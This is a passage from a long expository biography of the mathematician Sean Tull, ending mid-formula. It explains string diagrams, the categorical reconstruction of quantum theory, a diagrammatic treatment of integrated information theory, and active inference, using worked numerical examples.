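# Sean Tull: from categorical quantum foundations at Oxford to consciousness science and AI at Quantinuum

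## Training at Cambridge and Oxford, and the idea of a process theory

Sean Tull is a mathematician who works in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. Tull began in the foundations of quantum physics at the University of Oxford, went on to the mathematics of consciousness, and then took up concepts, causal models and interpretable artificial intelligence at the quantum computing company Quantinuum. The same notation, the string diagram, serves in all of these fields. The posts so far are:

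- Before October 2014: undergraduate and master's degrees in mathematics, University of Cambridge.
- October 2014 to June 2018: doctoral student, Department of Computer Science, University of Oxford.
- August to October 2018: research assistant, School of Informatics, University of Edinburgh.
- From November 2018: postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, with a Doctoral Prize from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder.
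- Afterwards: Cambridge Quantum, and then its successor Quantinuum.

The dates up to 2018 come from Tull's Oxford staff page, *Sean Tull*. For the later years, *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) lists Quantinuum's Oxford office as the address, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) lists London. An undated Quantinuum job notice, *Research Scientist interpretable compositional AI*, lists Tull in the company's Compositional Intelligence team.

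### The Oxford quantum group

Bob Coecke and Chris Heunen supervised Tull's doctorate. In the acknowledgements of the thesis, *Categorical Operational Physics* (Tull, 2019), Tull credits Coecke with the project's overall goal of deriving quantum theory from principles about processes. Tull describes Heunen as the main teacher in how to do research, who remained available even after moving to Edinburgh. Tull also thanks Robin Lorenz and a visitor, Johannes Kleiner, who both later became regular co-authors, for distracting talks about consciousness.

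Coecke had come to Oxford in 2001 and founded the Quantum Group there with the computer scientist Samson Abramsky. Coecke writes in *Bob Coecke* that it grew to 50 members. Heunen was already a postdoctoral researcher in the group in 2010, when an earlier page by Coecke, also titled *Bob Coecke*, listed Coecke and Abramsky as its joint heads. Coecke left for Cambridge Quantum in January 2021, and Jonathan Barrett and Aleks Kissinger now lead the group. The University of Oxford's *Quantum Group* page still lists diagrammatic reasoning among the group's interests, along with quantum software, error correction and causality.

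### The problem of 2004

The programme that Tull joined goes back to a conference paper on logic in computer science. Abramsky and Coecke (2004), in *A categorical semantics of quantum protocols*, wanted a better way to describe and verify procedures such as quantum teleportation. In teleportation, Alice holds a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, in an unknown state. She and Bob, who is somewhere else, each hold half of an entangled pair. Alice measures her two qubits together, gets one of four results, and sends it to Bob as two ordinary bits. Bob then applies whichever of four corrections matches the result, which puts his qubit in the original state of Alice's first qubit.

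The textbook proof represents the three qubits as a vector with eight complex entries, rewrites it in a different basis, and checks each of the four cases by matrix multiplication. The proof is correct, but it gives little idea of why the protocol works, and a variant of the protocol needs a new calculation. Abramsky and Coecke wanted general lemmas to replace such "ad hoc calculations with bras and kets" (physicists' notation for vectors).

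Abramsky and Coecke kept only what matters for composition. Preparing an entangled pair is a process with no input and two outputs, and obtaining a particular result in Alice's joint measurement is a process with two inputs and no output. For one of the four possible results, feeding an output of the preparation into an input of the measurement result gives, up to a numerical factor, a process that does nothing. In a diagram, this is a wire that bends up, down and up again and can be pulled straight, with Alice's unknown qubit at one end and Bob's at the other. For the other three results, a box remains on the wire, and Bob's correction is the inverse of that box. The argument does not use vectors, so it holds in any theory with bendable wires, and Abramsky and Coecke could reuse it for logic-gate teleportation, where a different entangled pair makes Bob receive a transformed version of the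 state.

Abramsky and Coecke had two more reasons to leave vectors and matrices in the background. In John von Neumann's standard formalism, the instruction that Bob's action depends on Alice's result appears only in the surrounding prose. Abramsky and Coecke added a structure, the biproduct, that represents such branching explicitly. They also observed that von Neumann's axioms fit quantum mechanics "perfectly, with no room to spare", which makes it hard to ask which features a given protocol needs. A more general definition makes it possible to ask this. Sets and relations, for instance, also have bendable wires, but the numbers available in that theory are too limited to support the full protocols.

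All of this reformulated known physics, and the main example was still Hilbert spaces, the vector spaces of quantum mechanics. The benefit was in proofs and in comparing theories. The approach became known as categorical quantum mechanics, and the paper won a test-of-time award from the same conference series in 2024.

### Systems, processes and diagrams

Process theories are the general setting for that work. *Integrated Information in Process Theories* (Tull and Kleiner, 2020) gives a short definition that one can build up in stages.

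A process theory has systems A, B, C and so on, and processes between them. A diagram shows a process f from A to B as a box with a wire A entering at the bottom and a wire B leaving at the top. If g is a process from B to C, then f and g compose in sequence to give a process g ∘ f from A to C, drawn by stacking the boxes. Every system also has an identity process that changes nothing, drawn as a plain wire.

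Processes also compose in parallel. Two systems A and B form a joint system A ⊗ B, drawn as two wires side by side, and two processes f and g form a joint process f ⊗ g, drawn as two boxes side by side. Wires may cross. A trivial system I stands for no system and is drawn as empty space. Mathematicians call the whole structure a symmetric monoidal category.

Written as algebra, these operations need many rules. One is the interchange law,

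(h ⊗ i) ∘ (f ⊗ g) = (h ∘ f) ⊗ (i ∘ g),

which equates two parallel layers in sequence with two sequences in parallel. As Waseem (2026), in *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing*, points out, both sides correspond to the same picture of four boxes, so in diagrams there is nothing left to prove. The physicist Roger Penrose invented the notation to keep track of the indices of tensors, Günter Hotz arrived at it independently for digital circuits, and in the 1990s André Joyal and Ross Street put it on a rigorous footing.

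The trivial system I allows processes that have no input, no output, or neither. A state of A is a process from I to A and can be thought of as a preparation. An effect is a process from A to I, which an experimenter might observe. A scalar is a process from I to I, so it has no wires. In the theories that matter here, scalars are non-negative numbers, and a state followed by an effect gives the probability of that observation. Scalars commute, so r ∘ s equals s ∘ r. Tull remarks in the thesis that this is surprising from the formal definition. It is obvious from the picture, because two boxes without wires can slide past each other.

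Discarding is an additional structure that is central to the thesis. Each system has a chosen effect that represents ignoring it, drawn in the diagrams as the electrical symbol for ground. Discarding a joint system must be the same as discarding each of its parts. Discarding some of a process's outputs leaves a marginal of that process. A process is causal if running it and then discarding its output is equivalent to discarding its input, so what happens to an ignored system makes no difference elsewhere. Tull takes discarding to belong to the experimenter's point of view. Physicists usually assume that the underlying laws are reversible, which means that nothing is discarded under them.

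Only some process theories include copying, a process from A to A ⊗ A. Discarding one copy leaves the original wire, and swapping the copies has no effect. *Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023) uses copying to feed the value of one variable into several mechanisms. Copying also distinguishes deterministic processes from random ones. A process is deterministic if applying it and then copying the output gives the same result as copying the input and then applying the process to each copy. A fair coin toss fails this test, because two copies of one toss always agree, while two separate tosses agree only half the time.

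### Classical and quantum, side by side

Classical probability and quantum theory are both process theories. In classical probability, a process is a table of non-negative numbers, one for each pair of input and output values. In quantum theory, a process is a completely positive map, which acts on the operators of a Hilbert space and keeps positive operators positive, even when it acts on only one part of a larger system.

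| | Classical probability | Quantum theory |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | finite sets | finite-dimensional Hilbert spaces |
| Processes | matrices of non-negative numbers | completely positive maps |
| Joint systems | pairs of values | tensor products |
| States with total 1 | probability distributions | density matrices |
| Discarding | sum over the values | trace (sum of the diagonal entries) |
| Causal processes | stochastic matrices (each column sums to 1) | trace-preserving maps |
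| Copying | yes | no |

The last row reflects the no-cloning theorem, by which no physical process copies an arbitrary quantum state.

A small classical example puts numbers into the diagrams. A machine produces a bit that is 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. The bit goes down a noisy line that turns a 0 into a 1 one time in ten, and a 1 into a 0 one time in five. The machine is a state, the line is a process, and the diagram, from bottom to top, is:

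```
        |  received bit
   +---------+
   |  line   |
   +---------+
        |  sent bit
   +---------+
   | machine |
   +---------+
```

To evaluate it, sum over the values of the wire in the middle. For processes f from X to Y and g from Y to Z the general rule is

$$(g \circ f)(z \mid x) = \sum_{y} g(z \mid y)\, f(y \mid x),$$

which is matrix multiplication. Here the columns of the first matrix stand for the sent bit and the rows for the received bit:

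$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.69 \\ 0.31 \end{pmatrix}$$

The received bit is therefore 0 with probability 0.69. Now suppose that someone copies the bit before it enters the line and keeps the copy as a record. The dot is the copying process:

```
  record |         |  received bit
         |    +---------+
         |    |  line   |
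         |    +---------+
         |         |
         +----●----+
              |  sent bit
         +---------+
         | machine |
         +---------+
```

This diagram has two outputs, so its value is a joint distribution. The record and the received bit are both 0 with probability 0.63 and both 1 with probability 0.24. The record is 0 and the received bit is 1 with probability 0.07, and the reverse has probability 0.06. Discarding the record means summing over it, which gives 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 for a received 0, as before. Discarding the received bit gives 0.7 and 0.3, the bias of the machine. This second result needs no arithmetic, because the line is causal. A ground symbol on its output can therefore be moved to its input, which removes the box, and a copy with one branch discarded is a plain wire.

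In quantum theory, discarding part of a system can leave the rest random even when the state of the whole is completely known. For example, two qubits in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 are in a pure state, which means that no further information could sharpen it. Discarding one qubit by taking the trace over it leaves the other with a density matrix that has 1/2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so measuring it in the basis of |0⟩ and |1⟩ gives either result with equal probability. This cannot happen with classical bits, because an observer who knows the exact value of a pair knows the value of each bit.

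### Functors

A functor F maps one category to another. It sends each system A to a system F(A), and each process f from A to B to a process F(f) from F(A) to F(B). It must respect composition, so that F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f), and send identities to identities. For process theories, it must also respect parallel composition. A functor therefore takes any diagram to one of the same shape, as Lorenz and Tull put it in their 2026 paper.

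Without its numbers, the first diagram above consists of two blank boxes and two wires. A functor assigns the set {0, 1} to each wire, the column (0.7, 0.3) to one box and the 2 × 2 matrix to the other. A machine with a different bias corresponds to a different functor on the same blank diagram. A third functor might assign qubits to the wires and quantum processes to the boxes. The second diagram cannot be interpreted in quantum theory this way, because a functor would have to map the copying dot to a copying process, and quantum theory has none. Tull and colleagues later based their definition of an AI model on this separation, with the blank diagram as the model's structure and the functor as its implementation.

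Functors can also lose information. For example, one functor from linear maps between Hilbert spaces to quantum processes sends a map f to the operation a ↦ f a f†, where f† is the adjoint of f. It sends two linear maps that differ only by an overall phase, a factor e^{iθ}, to the same quantum process, since no experiment can distinguish them. Tull worked on several problems in the thesis, including how to recover the linear maps from the processes alone.

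## Rebuilding quantum theory from principles, 2014 to 2019

When Tull arrived in Oxford, categorical quantum mechanics had a language for quantum processes, but nobody had shown that some list of features written in that language singles out quantum theory. A proof of this kind, called a quantum reconstruction, starts from a few principles that a physical theory might obey and concludes that any theory obeying them must be quantum theory. Coecke and Raymond Lal had called for a categorical reconstruction in 2011, and Coecke then suggested it as the goal of Tull's doctorate. The wish for better foundations is much older. Tull recounts that von Neumann was dissatisfied with the Hilbert space formalism soon after he first made it precise.

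### What earlier reconstructions assumed

Tull credits Lucien Hardy with the first reconstruction of quantum theory in terms of information, in 2001, and Giulio Chiribella, Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Paolo Perinotti with the first fully operational one, in 2011. Operational principles concern what an experimenter can do rather than what the world is made of. Both results select quantum theory from a large class of probabilistic theories, in which scalars are probabilities from the outset.

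These theories usually come with a further assumption, tomography, by which the probabilities in experiments determine a process completely. Take two processes f and g from A to B, and allow the experimenter any extra system C, any joint state ω of A and C, and any effect e on B and C. Tomography is the rule

$$e \circ (f \otimes \mathrm{id}_C) \circ \omega = e \circ (g \otimes \mathrm{id}_C) \circ \omega \ \text{ for all } C, \omega, e \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = g.$$

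For example, someone who prepares the same unknown qubit state many times and measures its spin along three perpendicular axes obtains three probabilities that fix the density matrix. *Finite* tomography also requires that the processes from A to B span a finite-dimensional real vector space. *Local* tomography also requires that the state of a joint system can be identified by measuring its parts separately and then comparing the results.

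The assumption is reasonable as physics, since there is little reason to treat two processes as different if no experiment can distinguish them. Tull objects that it introduces real numbers and vector spaces before the principles are used, and moves the result further from formal logic. It also excludes theories without numerical probabilities, such as sets and relations, where a scalar shows only whether something is possible.

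### Operational theories as categories

Before trying to reconstruct quantum theory, Tull looked for a way to describe experiments with category theory. *Operational Theories of Physics as Categories* (Tull, 2016) starts from systems, events and tests. A test on a system A has finitely many possible outcomes. Each outcome x corresponds to an event, which is a process from A to some system Bₓ, and exactly one of these events occurs each time the test is run.

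Experimenters can use an outcome to choose the next test, which Tull calls control, or they can ignore the difference between two outcomes and merge their events into one, which is coarse-graining. Suppose someone measures whether a qubit is in state |0⟩ or |1⟩, flips it if the result is 1, and then forgets the result. Flipping the qubit based on the result is control, and forgetting the result is coarse-graining. Together they make a single process that resets any qubit to |0⟩.

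A few more rules complete the definition. There is an impossible event, written 0, between any two systems, and every effect e has a unique partner e⊥ with which it forms a yes-no test. Discarding then needs no separate axiom, because an effect that is certain to occur forms a test with 0 and so must be 0's unique partner. Each scalar p has an analogue of 1 − p, but scalars need not be probabilities. In one of Tull's examples the scalars are all the integers, including negative ones, and excluding such cases requires another axiom.

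All this structure of tests and merging rules fits inside a single category by means of the coproduct, or sum. The coproduct B₁ + B₂ stands for a system that is either a B₁ or a B₂, with a label to say which. A test with n outcomes becomes one arrow from A to B₁ + … + Bₙ, and coarse-graining means deleting the label. Tull proves that operational theories with such sums correspond exactly to what the paper calls operational categories. Quantum theory on Hilbert spaces does not have these sums, but Tull shows how to add them to any theory. In the quantum case, this produces the finite-dimensional C*-algebras, which describe systems that may be quantum, classical or a combination.

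The coproducts come from effectus theory, a branch of categorical logic that Bart Jacobs and colleagues developed for quantum computation. The paper began as an attempt to find an experimental meaning for effectus theory, and it identifies effectuses with the operational theories that satisfy two extra axioms.

### Superposition up to a phase

Coproducts of this sort describe classical alternatives. Superposition requires something different, and the difficulty is already visible in one qubit.

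In the category of Hilbert spaces and linear maps, a qubit is the coproduct of two copies of the one-dimensional space I. This means that for any vectors v and w in a space C, there is exactly one linear map h with h|0⟩ = v and h|1⟩ = w, given by the matrix with columns v and w. But if maps that differ only by an overall phase are treated as the same, v and w are defined only up to a phase, and many different maps h meet the condition. For example, the identity and the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 both leave the states |0⟩ and |1⟩ unchanged, but they send (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 to two different states, which a measurement can distinguish with certainty.

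The solution of Tull (2018), in *Quotient Categories and Phases*, is to weaken the definition by just this amount. A phased coproduct of A and B is a system A ∔ B with inclusions κ_A and κ_B. Any pair of processes from A and B to C extends to at least one process h on A ∔ B, and any two extensions h and h′ satisfy

$$h' = h \circ U, \qquad U \circ \kappa_A = \kappa_A, \qquad U \circ \kappa_B = \kappa_B.$$

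Tull calls such a U a phase. For the qubit the phases are

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & e^{i\theta} \end{pmatrix},$$

and an ordinary coproduct is the special case in which the identity is the only phase. In the thesis the illustration is Schrödinger's cat: "alive + dead" is one superposition among many of the form "alive + e^{iθ} dead".

The same paper shows how to recover linear maps from physical processes. On a qubit, the identity and i times the identity differ only by an overall factor, so they are the same process. With a third dimension added as a reference, they become the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1, 1) and (i, i, 1), which differ by more than an overall factor and so are distinct processes. Tull's construction, GP (for "global phases"), extends this idea to other systems. Its objects are the systems A ∔ I, and its arrows are the processes that take A into B and leave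 the reference copy of I unchanged. Each linear map f then appears once, as the process that acts as f on A and as 1 on the reference. Applied to Hilbert spaces with maps up to phase, GP returns Hilbert spaces with ordinary linear maps, including the addition that describes superposition. It also recovers the original vector spaces from projective geometry, where vectors that differ by any non-zero factor count as equal.

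### The four principles

*A Categorical Reconstruction of Quantum Theory* (Tull, 2018) adapts the principles of Chiribella, D'Ariano and Perinotti to process theories with discarding, impossible processes, bendable wires and a dagger. The dagger is an operation that turns every diagram upside down, and in quantum theory it takes the adjoint.

One more notion is necessary. A process is pure if nothing outside it holds information about it: whenever it is the marginal of a larger process, the additional output is just a separate, unrelated state. Leaving aside some technical conditions, the principles are these:

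- Strong purification: every process is the marginal of a pure one, and any two pure processes of the same type with that marginal differ only by a reversible process on the discarded output.
- Kernels: for every process, the inputs on which it can never occur make up a system of their own, and a yes-no test separates this system from its complement.
- Pure exclusion: for every pure state of a non-trivial system, there is some possible test result that never occurs in that state.
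- Conditioning: given two perfectly distinguishable pure states |0⟩ and |1⟩, and any states ρ and σ, some process outputs ρ when it receives |0⟩ and σ when it receives |1⟩.

Classical probability satisfies all of these principles except strong purification, which implies that every do-nothing process is pure. Classically, doing nothing to a bit is the same as copying it and discarding one copy, and the discarded copy is correlated with the one that remains. Strong purification therefore excludes copying. Tull proves that, given the other principles, conditioning amounts to coarse-graining. Discarding a control system that chooses between f and g leaves the process "f or g".

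### From the principles to a ring S

The theorem needs one condition on scalars, boundedness, which forbids any scalar larger than every whole number. A non-trivial theory that satisfies it and the four principles is equivalent to a theory Quant_S for some ring S, a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication. In ordinary quantum theory every process has the form

$$\rho \mapsto \sum_i M_i\, \rho\, M_i^\dagger,$$

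where the Mᵢ are matrices of complex numbers. Quant_S has the same form with entries from S, and S must resemble the complex numbers in certain ways. For any a and b in S, for example, there is a c with a†a + b†b = c†c.

Tull's proof first finds a system with two pure states that are each other's complements, and shows that among pure processes it is the phased coproduct of I with itself, that is, a qubit. Larger superpositions follow, and GP then turns the pure processes into a category with addition. Nothing so far provides subtraction, without which there is no destructive interference. It comes from a short argument. Some reversible process takes the first basis state of the qubit to the normalised form of (1, 1). It takes the second to a state (a, b) that has unit length and is orthogonal to (1, 1), so a†a + b†b = 1 and a + b = 0. Therefore

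$$0 = (a+b)^\dagger (a+b) = 1 + (a^\dagger b + b^\dagger a),$$

and the bracket on the right is −1.

Tull then shows that every system is finite by splitting one-dimensional pieces off it one at a time. A closed loop of the system's wire represents a scalar, which in quantum theory is the dimension. If the splitting never ended, this scalar would exceed every whole number, contrary to boundedness. Pure processes are therefore matrices over S, and a construction by Peter Selinger recovers the other processes by doubling each diagram and joining up the discarded wires. Tull writes in the thesis that this is, to the best of Tull's knowledge, the first quantum reconstruction to start without vector space assumptions.

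### Why real quantum theory survives

Suppose the scalars are the non-negative real numbers, as in any theory with ordinary probabilities. They are exactly the elements of S of the form s†s. Tull uses the fact that they have square roots to show that the elements with s† = s are the differences of scalars, which are the real numbers. If S contains nothing else, it is the real numbers. Otherwise, −1 has a square root i in S, every element has the form x + iy with x and y real, and S is the complex numbers. A probabilistic theory that obeys the principles is therefore either standard quantum theory or its version over real Hilbert spaces.

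Most reconstructions exclude the real version of quantum theory because they assume local tomography. An unnormalised density matrix of one real qubit is a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with 3 free entries, and that of two real qubits is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with 10. Separate measurements on the two qubits supply only 3 × 3 = 9 independent numbers, so they leave one parameter undetermined. Two complex qubits have 16 parameters, and separate measurements supply all 4 × 4 = 16. Tull regards the appearance of the real theory as a pleasing consequence of not assuming local tomography. To obtain only the complex theory, one can add local tomography or require every phase to have a square root. The second condition excludes the real theory because the phase with diagonal entries 1 and −1 has no square root over the real numbers. Tull hoped for a more natural categorical property that would distinguish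 the two theories.

### What was still open in 2019

The dagger is the weakest point of the reconstruction. It turns the preparation of a pure state into a test for that state, but it has no clear experimental meaning for mixed processes. Tull concedes that this makes the reconstruction less operational than that of Chiribella, D'Ariano and Perinotti. In effect, Tull replaced one strong assumption, tomography, with another, the dagger. In the thesis, Tull proposes deriving the dagger from purification or doing without it.

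Bendable wires restrict the theorem to finite dimensions, but much of physics, including the position of a single particle, requires infinite ones. Strong purification excludes classical systems, so the theorem does not cover the C*-algebras of the 2016 paper. Tull expected that a shorter, more natural list of principles would suffice, and did not know whether division by non-zero elements is always possible in the theorem's rings S. The result is neutral on the interpretation of quantum theory, because operational principles concern procedures and do not specify what underlies them.

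### Joint papers and the end of the doctorate

*Two Roads to Classicality* (Coecke, Selby and Tull, 2017), a paper from the middle of Tull's doctorate, compares two ways to obtain classical systems from a quantum-like theory. The first starts with mixing, and treats lists of systems as new systems and matrices of processes as the processes between them. The second starts with decoherence, which sets the off-diagonal entries of a density matrix to zero. Doing this twice has the same effect as doing it once, and any causal process with that property can define a new system, whose processes are those that it leaves unchanged. In finite-dimensional quantum theory, both routes lead to the C*-algebras, but in some other theories, including sets and relations, they give different results. Coecke and colleagues interpret decoherence as a leak of information into the environment, with quantum systems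 leaking least and classical ones most.

Tull also worked with Aleks Kissinger and Bas Westerbaan on a pictorial proof that quantum key distribution is secure. In quantum key distribution, two people use quantum systems to agree on a secret key, and they can detect an eavesdropper by the disturbance the eavesdropping causes. *Tensor Topology* (2018), with Pau Enrique Moliner and Heunen, is purer mathematics and studies spatial features of monoidal categories.

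Perinotti, whose principles Tull had adapted, examined the thesis with Dan Marsden. After the three months at Edinburgh, Tull returned to Oxford on the Doctoral Prize and posted a third version of the reconstruction paper in February 2019.

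## Consciousness theories in diagrams, from 2018

Tull returned to Oxford in November 2018 on a Doctoral Prize, which funded his move into a new subject, the mathematics of consciousness. Much of the work on two papers in this area dates from the next nine months. He wrote both with Johannes Kleiner, a mathematician and physicist who was then a postdoctoral researcher in theoretical physics at the Leibniz University of Hanover.

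Kleiner (2019) points out in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* that two people cannot check whether they attach the same ineffable quality, such as the look of red, to the same mathematical object. A mathematical theory of experience should therefore give the same results when someone relabels those qualities.

Kleiner and Robin Lorenz also built up a community around such questions. They founded an online seminar on mind and matter and ran it throughout 2018, according to *Categorical Theories of Consciousness*, a 2020 grant proposal by Kleiner, Tull and colleagues. Both then helped to organise Models of Consciousness, a conference at Oxford's Mathematical Institute in September 2019. It had close to 100 participants, and the invited speakers included Roger Penrose. Tull gave a talk there on "Generalised integrated information theories". In their joint papers, Tull and Kleiner thank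 this conference and two workshops, in Cambridge and in Dorfgastein, Austria, but do not explain how their collaboration began.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. It starts from experience and works back to the brain. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) lists the six properties that the theory's current version takes as axioms: experience exists, exists for itself, and is specific, unified, definite and structured. The next step is to find physical systems whose causal structure has matching properties. Unity, for instance, requires a system whose parts affect one another. A row of a thousand unconnected light sensors does not meet this requirement, because separating the sensors would not change how they behave.

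The calculation compares a system with versions of itself that have some connections cut. Take two bits that copy each other at every step, now in the state (1, 0). The second bit will certainly be 1 next, because it copies the first. Now cut that connection by replacing the first bit with noise, a fair coin toss. The second bit will then be 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. IIT 3.0, the 2014 version that Tull and Kleiner studied, measures the difference by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Here half the probability moves from one value to the other, a distance of 1, so the result is 1/2.

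So far this is only the effect of one bit on the other, not Φ, the theory's measure of the amount of consciousness. The same calculation for the past also gives 1/2, since a 1 in the first bit now means the second bit was 1 a step ago. The first bit therefore scores 1/2, and by symmetry so does the second. The pair, treated as a single unit, scores 0 at this stage because it divides without loss into two separate copying links. To get Φ, one collects the results for every part, recalculates them for every permitted cut of the system, and finds the cut that changes them least. One then repeats this for every subsystem, because the theory locates the experience in the subsystem with the highest Φ.

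### From an algorithm to a map

IIT 3.0 reached its readers largely through worked examples, and it covered only simple classical systems. Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, asked which structures the algorithm really uses. Their answer is a generalised IIT, a map

$$\mathbf{Sys} \xrightarrow{\ \mathbb{E}\ } \mathbf{Exp}$$

from a class of physical systems to a class of spaces of experience. It sends each system S to the space of experiences that S could have, and each state s of S to the experience E(S, s) that S has in that state. Three ingredients determine the map:

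- Systems: each has a set of states, some subsystems, and some ways to decompose it, with a cut version of the system for each decomposition.
- Experience spaces: every experience has an intensity, any two experiences have a distance between them, and one can rescale an experience to any intensity.
- Cause and effect repertoires: for any two subsystems M and P, these describe how the present state of M constrains the previous and next states of P, and how the constraint changes when one decomposes M and P.

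The rest is one operation, which the algorithm uses twice. If e is an element of an experience space and ē(z) is what e becomes under the decomposition z, the integration level of e is

$$\varphi(e) = \min_{z \neq 1} d\big(e, \bar e(z)\big),$$

where 1 is the trivial decomposition that cuts nothing. The algorithm first applies this to the repertoires, keeps the most integrated ones, and rescales them to their integration level. It then does the same with the collection of all the results. Φ is the intensity of the final element, and what remains after setting the intensity to 1 is the quality of the experience.

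The separation helped with criticisms that Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano had made in 2019. IIT 3.0 requires time to pass in steps, but one can instead define the repertoires from the whole trajectory of a state. The theory also requires a uniform distribution over states, which does not exist for a quantity that can be any positive number, but a uniform measure such as length can replace it. Kleiner and Tull do not consider these definitions satisfactory as a general theory, but use them to show that the repair affects only the ingredients and leaves the algorithm almost unchanged. A third criticism was that the choice of distance is arbitrary. They reply that the distance between two experiences should reflect how similar they feel, which researchers can already measure for colours.

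The algorithm repeatedly selects the most integrated part, but parts can tie, and the choice between them can change Φ. Kleiner and Tull call this a case of ill-definedness and leave it unresolved.

### The same theory from any process theory

The companion paper, *Integrated Information in Process Theories*, obtains the ingredients from diagrams. A decomposition of a system S is a reversible process that splits its wire into two, A and A′. The system also has a causal process T from S to S, which describes one step of time. Besides discarding, the construction needs a completely mixed state for each system, which stands for pure noise. The effect of M on P is then:

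```
       P         (discarded)
       |              |  P'
   +----------------------+
   |          T           |
   +----------------------+
       |              |  M'
       M           (noise)
```

Everything outside M receives noise, the system takes one step, and everything outside P is discarded. For the cause repertoire, Tull and Kleiner turn T upside down with the dagger and rescale the result where necessary. A cut replaces the input each half of the system receives from the other with noise. These operations, together with a distance between states, are enough to run the algorithm.

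For quantum processes, the construction gives a version of the quantum IIT that Paolo Zanardi, Michael Tomka and Lorenzo Campos Venuti proposed in 2018. The two-bit example also works for qubits. If two qubits swap states at every step and the first is in state |1⟩, the second will be in state |1⟩ at the next step. If noise replaces the first qubit, the second will instead have the density matrix with 1/2 in both diagonal entries. The trace distance between these two states, the usual quantum measure of difference, is again 1/2.

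Applied to classical processes, the plain construction gives only what Tull and Kleiner call a toy model of IIT 3.0. IIT 3.0 makes cuts in one direction only, and it calculates the effect on each element separately before multiplying the results. These separate calculations require a copy of the mechanism's state for every element, which quantum theory does not allow. Tull and Kleiner could therefore combine quantum IIT with the toy model in one framework, but not with IIT 3.0.

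Although the setting is categorical, the map from systems to experiences is not a functor, because neither side has processes between its objects for the map to preserve. Tull and Kleiner wanted to make it one, and expected this to require changing IIT.

### The FQXi project

*New Scientist* put Michael Brooks's article on the mathematics of consciousness on the cover of its 2 May 2020 issue. The grant proposal describes the article as centring on the work on IIT. The journal version of that work, Kleiner and Tull (2021), appeared in June 2021, when Tull was already at Cambridge Quantum.

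The proposal went to the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds research on basic problems in physics and neighbouring fields. FQXi's *Categorical Theories of Consciousness* lists Tull, at the Topos Institute, as the awardee. The Topos Institute is a non-profit centre for applied category theory and was then setting up an Oxford branch. The co-investigators were Kleiner, Coecke and Quanlong Wang, an Oxford researcher who worked on graphical languages for quantum computing. The grant was over $100,000, according to *Quanthoven's Fifth*, an article for FQXi (Stuart, 2022).

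The plan was to express three more theories as diagrams, and then to unify the theories of consciousness:

- Predictive processing holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its model by the errors. On one proposal, the model that does best at this determines what a person experiences.
- Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a widely connected network makes it available across the brain. The team wanted to turn this into conditions on a network, such as a workspace with links to and from every component that represents only one content at a time.
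- Conscious agent networks, an idea of Donald Hoffman and Chetan Prakash, make minds fundamental. The planned map would run from agents to the physical world that appears to them.

Only the first of these led to a paper by Tull. *Active Inference in String Diagrams*, from 2023, formalises predictive processing but leaves its link to consciousness for later. The bibliography dblp lists no publications by Tull on the workspace theory or on conscious agents up to January 2025. Kleiner's Munich dissertation, *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science* (2024), reprints the three papers with Tull and has no chapter on either theory. The unification depended on these missing parts. Another difficulty, acknowledged in the proposal, is that the theories may not be about the same thing. Workspace theory grew out of experiments on whether people notice a stimulus, while IIT is meant to describe a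 whole experience at once.

The project made more progress on its other aim, building a community. Tull joined Kleiner and Lorenz in running a new online seminar, Mathematical Consciousness Science, to which about 1,300 researchers eventually subscribed. According to Kleiner, the seminar helped lead to the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science, which Tull listed as an affiliation in 2023. That year, Tull, Kleiner and three others published a journal editorial on the foundations of models of consciousness.

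### Active inference in diagrams

Toby St Clere Smithe, Tull and Kleiner's co-author on the 2023 paper, came from computational neuroscience. In *Compositional Active Inference*, a talk at the Topos Institute, Smithe (2021) described being dissatisfied with the field because its models did not fit together and its groups kept reinventing one another's concepts. Smithe had already shown how Bayesian updates compose, and had built an account of active inference from "statistical games". *Active Inference in String Diagrams* (Tull, Kleiner and Smithe, 2023) instead uses plain diagrams of the kind that Lorenz and Tull had used for causal models.

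Karl Friston and collaborators developed active inference, a branch of predictive processing. In active inference, an agent has a generative model, a diagram of how hidden states of the world produce observations. The machine and the noisy line from the start of Tull's story can serve as a generative model, with the sent bit as the hidden state and the received bit as the observation. Before seeing the received bit, the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to a 0 having been sent. After receiving a 0, it uses Bayes' rule to raise this probability to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91.

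An agent can update on an uncertain observation in more than one way. Suppose it is only 80% sure that it received a 0. It can work out the probability that a 0 was sent for each possible observation and take the weighted average, which gives 0.78. Or it can weight the joint probabilities first and normalise once at the end, which gives 0.84. In the diagrams, the two methods differ only in whether the observation lies outside or inside the box that marks normalisation. Tull and colleagues leave open which method, if either, the brain approximates.

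Exact updating requires a sum over all hidden states, which is impractical in a large model. The agent therefore chooses a simpler distribution q over the hidden states and adjusts it to make the free energy small. For a definite observation o, this is

$$F(q) = D\big(q,\, M(\cdot \mid o)\big) - \log M(o).$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals the exact answer M(·|o). M(o) is the probability the model assigns to the observation. In the example, with a definite 0 and natural logarithms, keeping the old belief of 0.7 gives F = 0.56, while the exact answer gives the minimum, 0.37.

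Actions enter the model as another hidden variable. The agent has habits E(π), which are prior probabilities for each policy π, and preferences about future observations. It asks which policy it must be following, given what it sees now and given that it will get what it prefers. The standard formula for the answer is

$$\text{plan}(\pi) \propto E(\pi)\, e^{-F(\pi) - G(\pi)},$$

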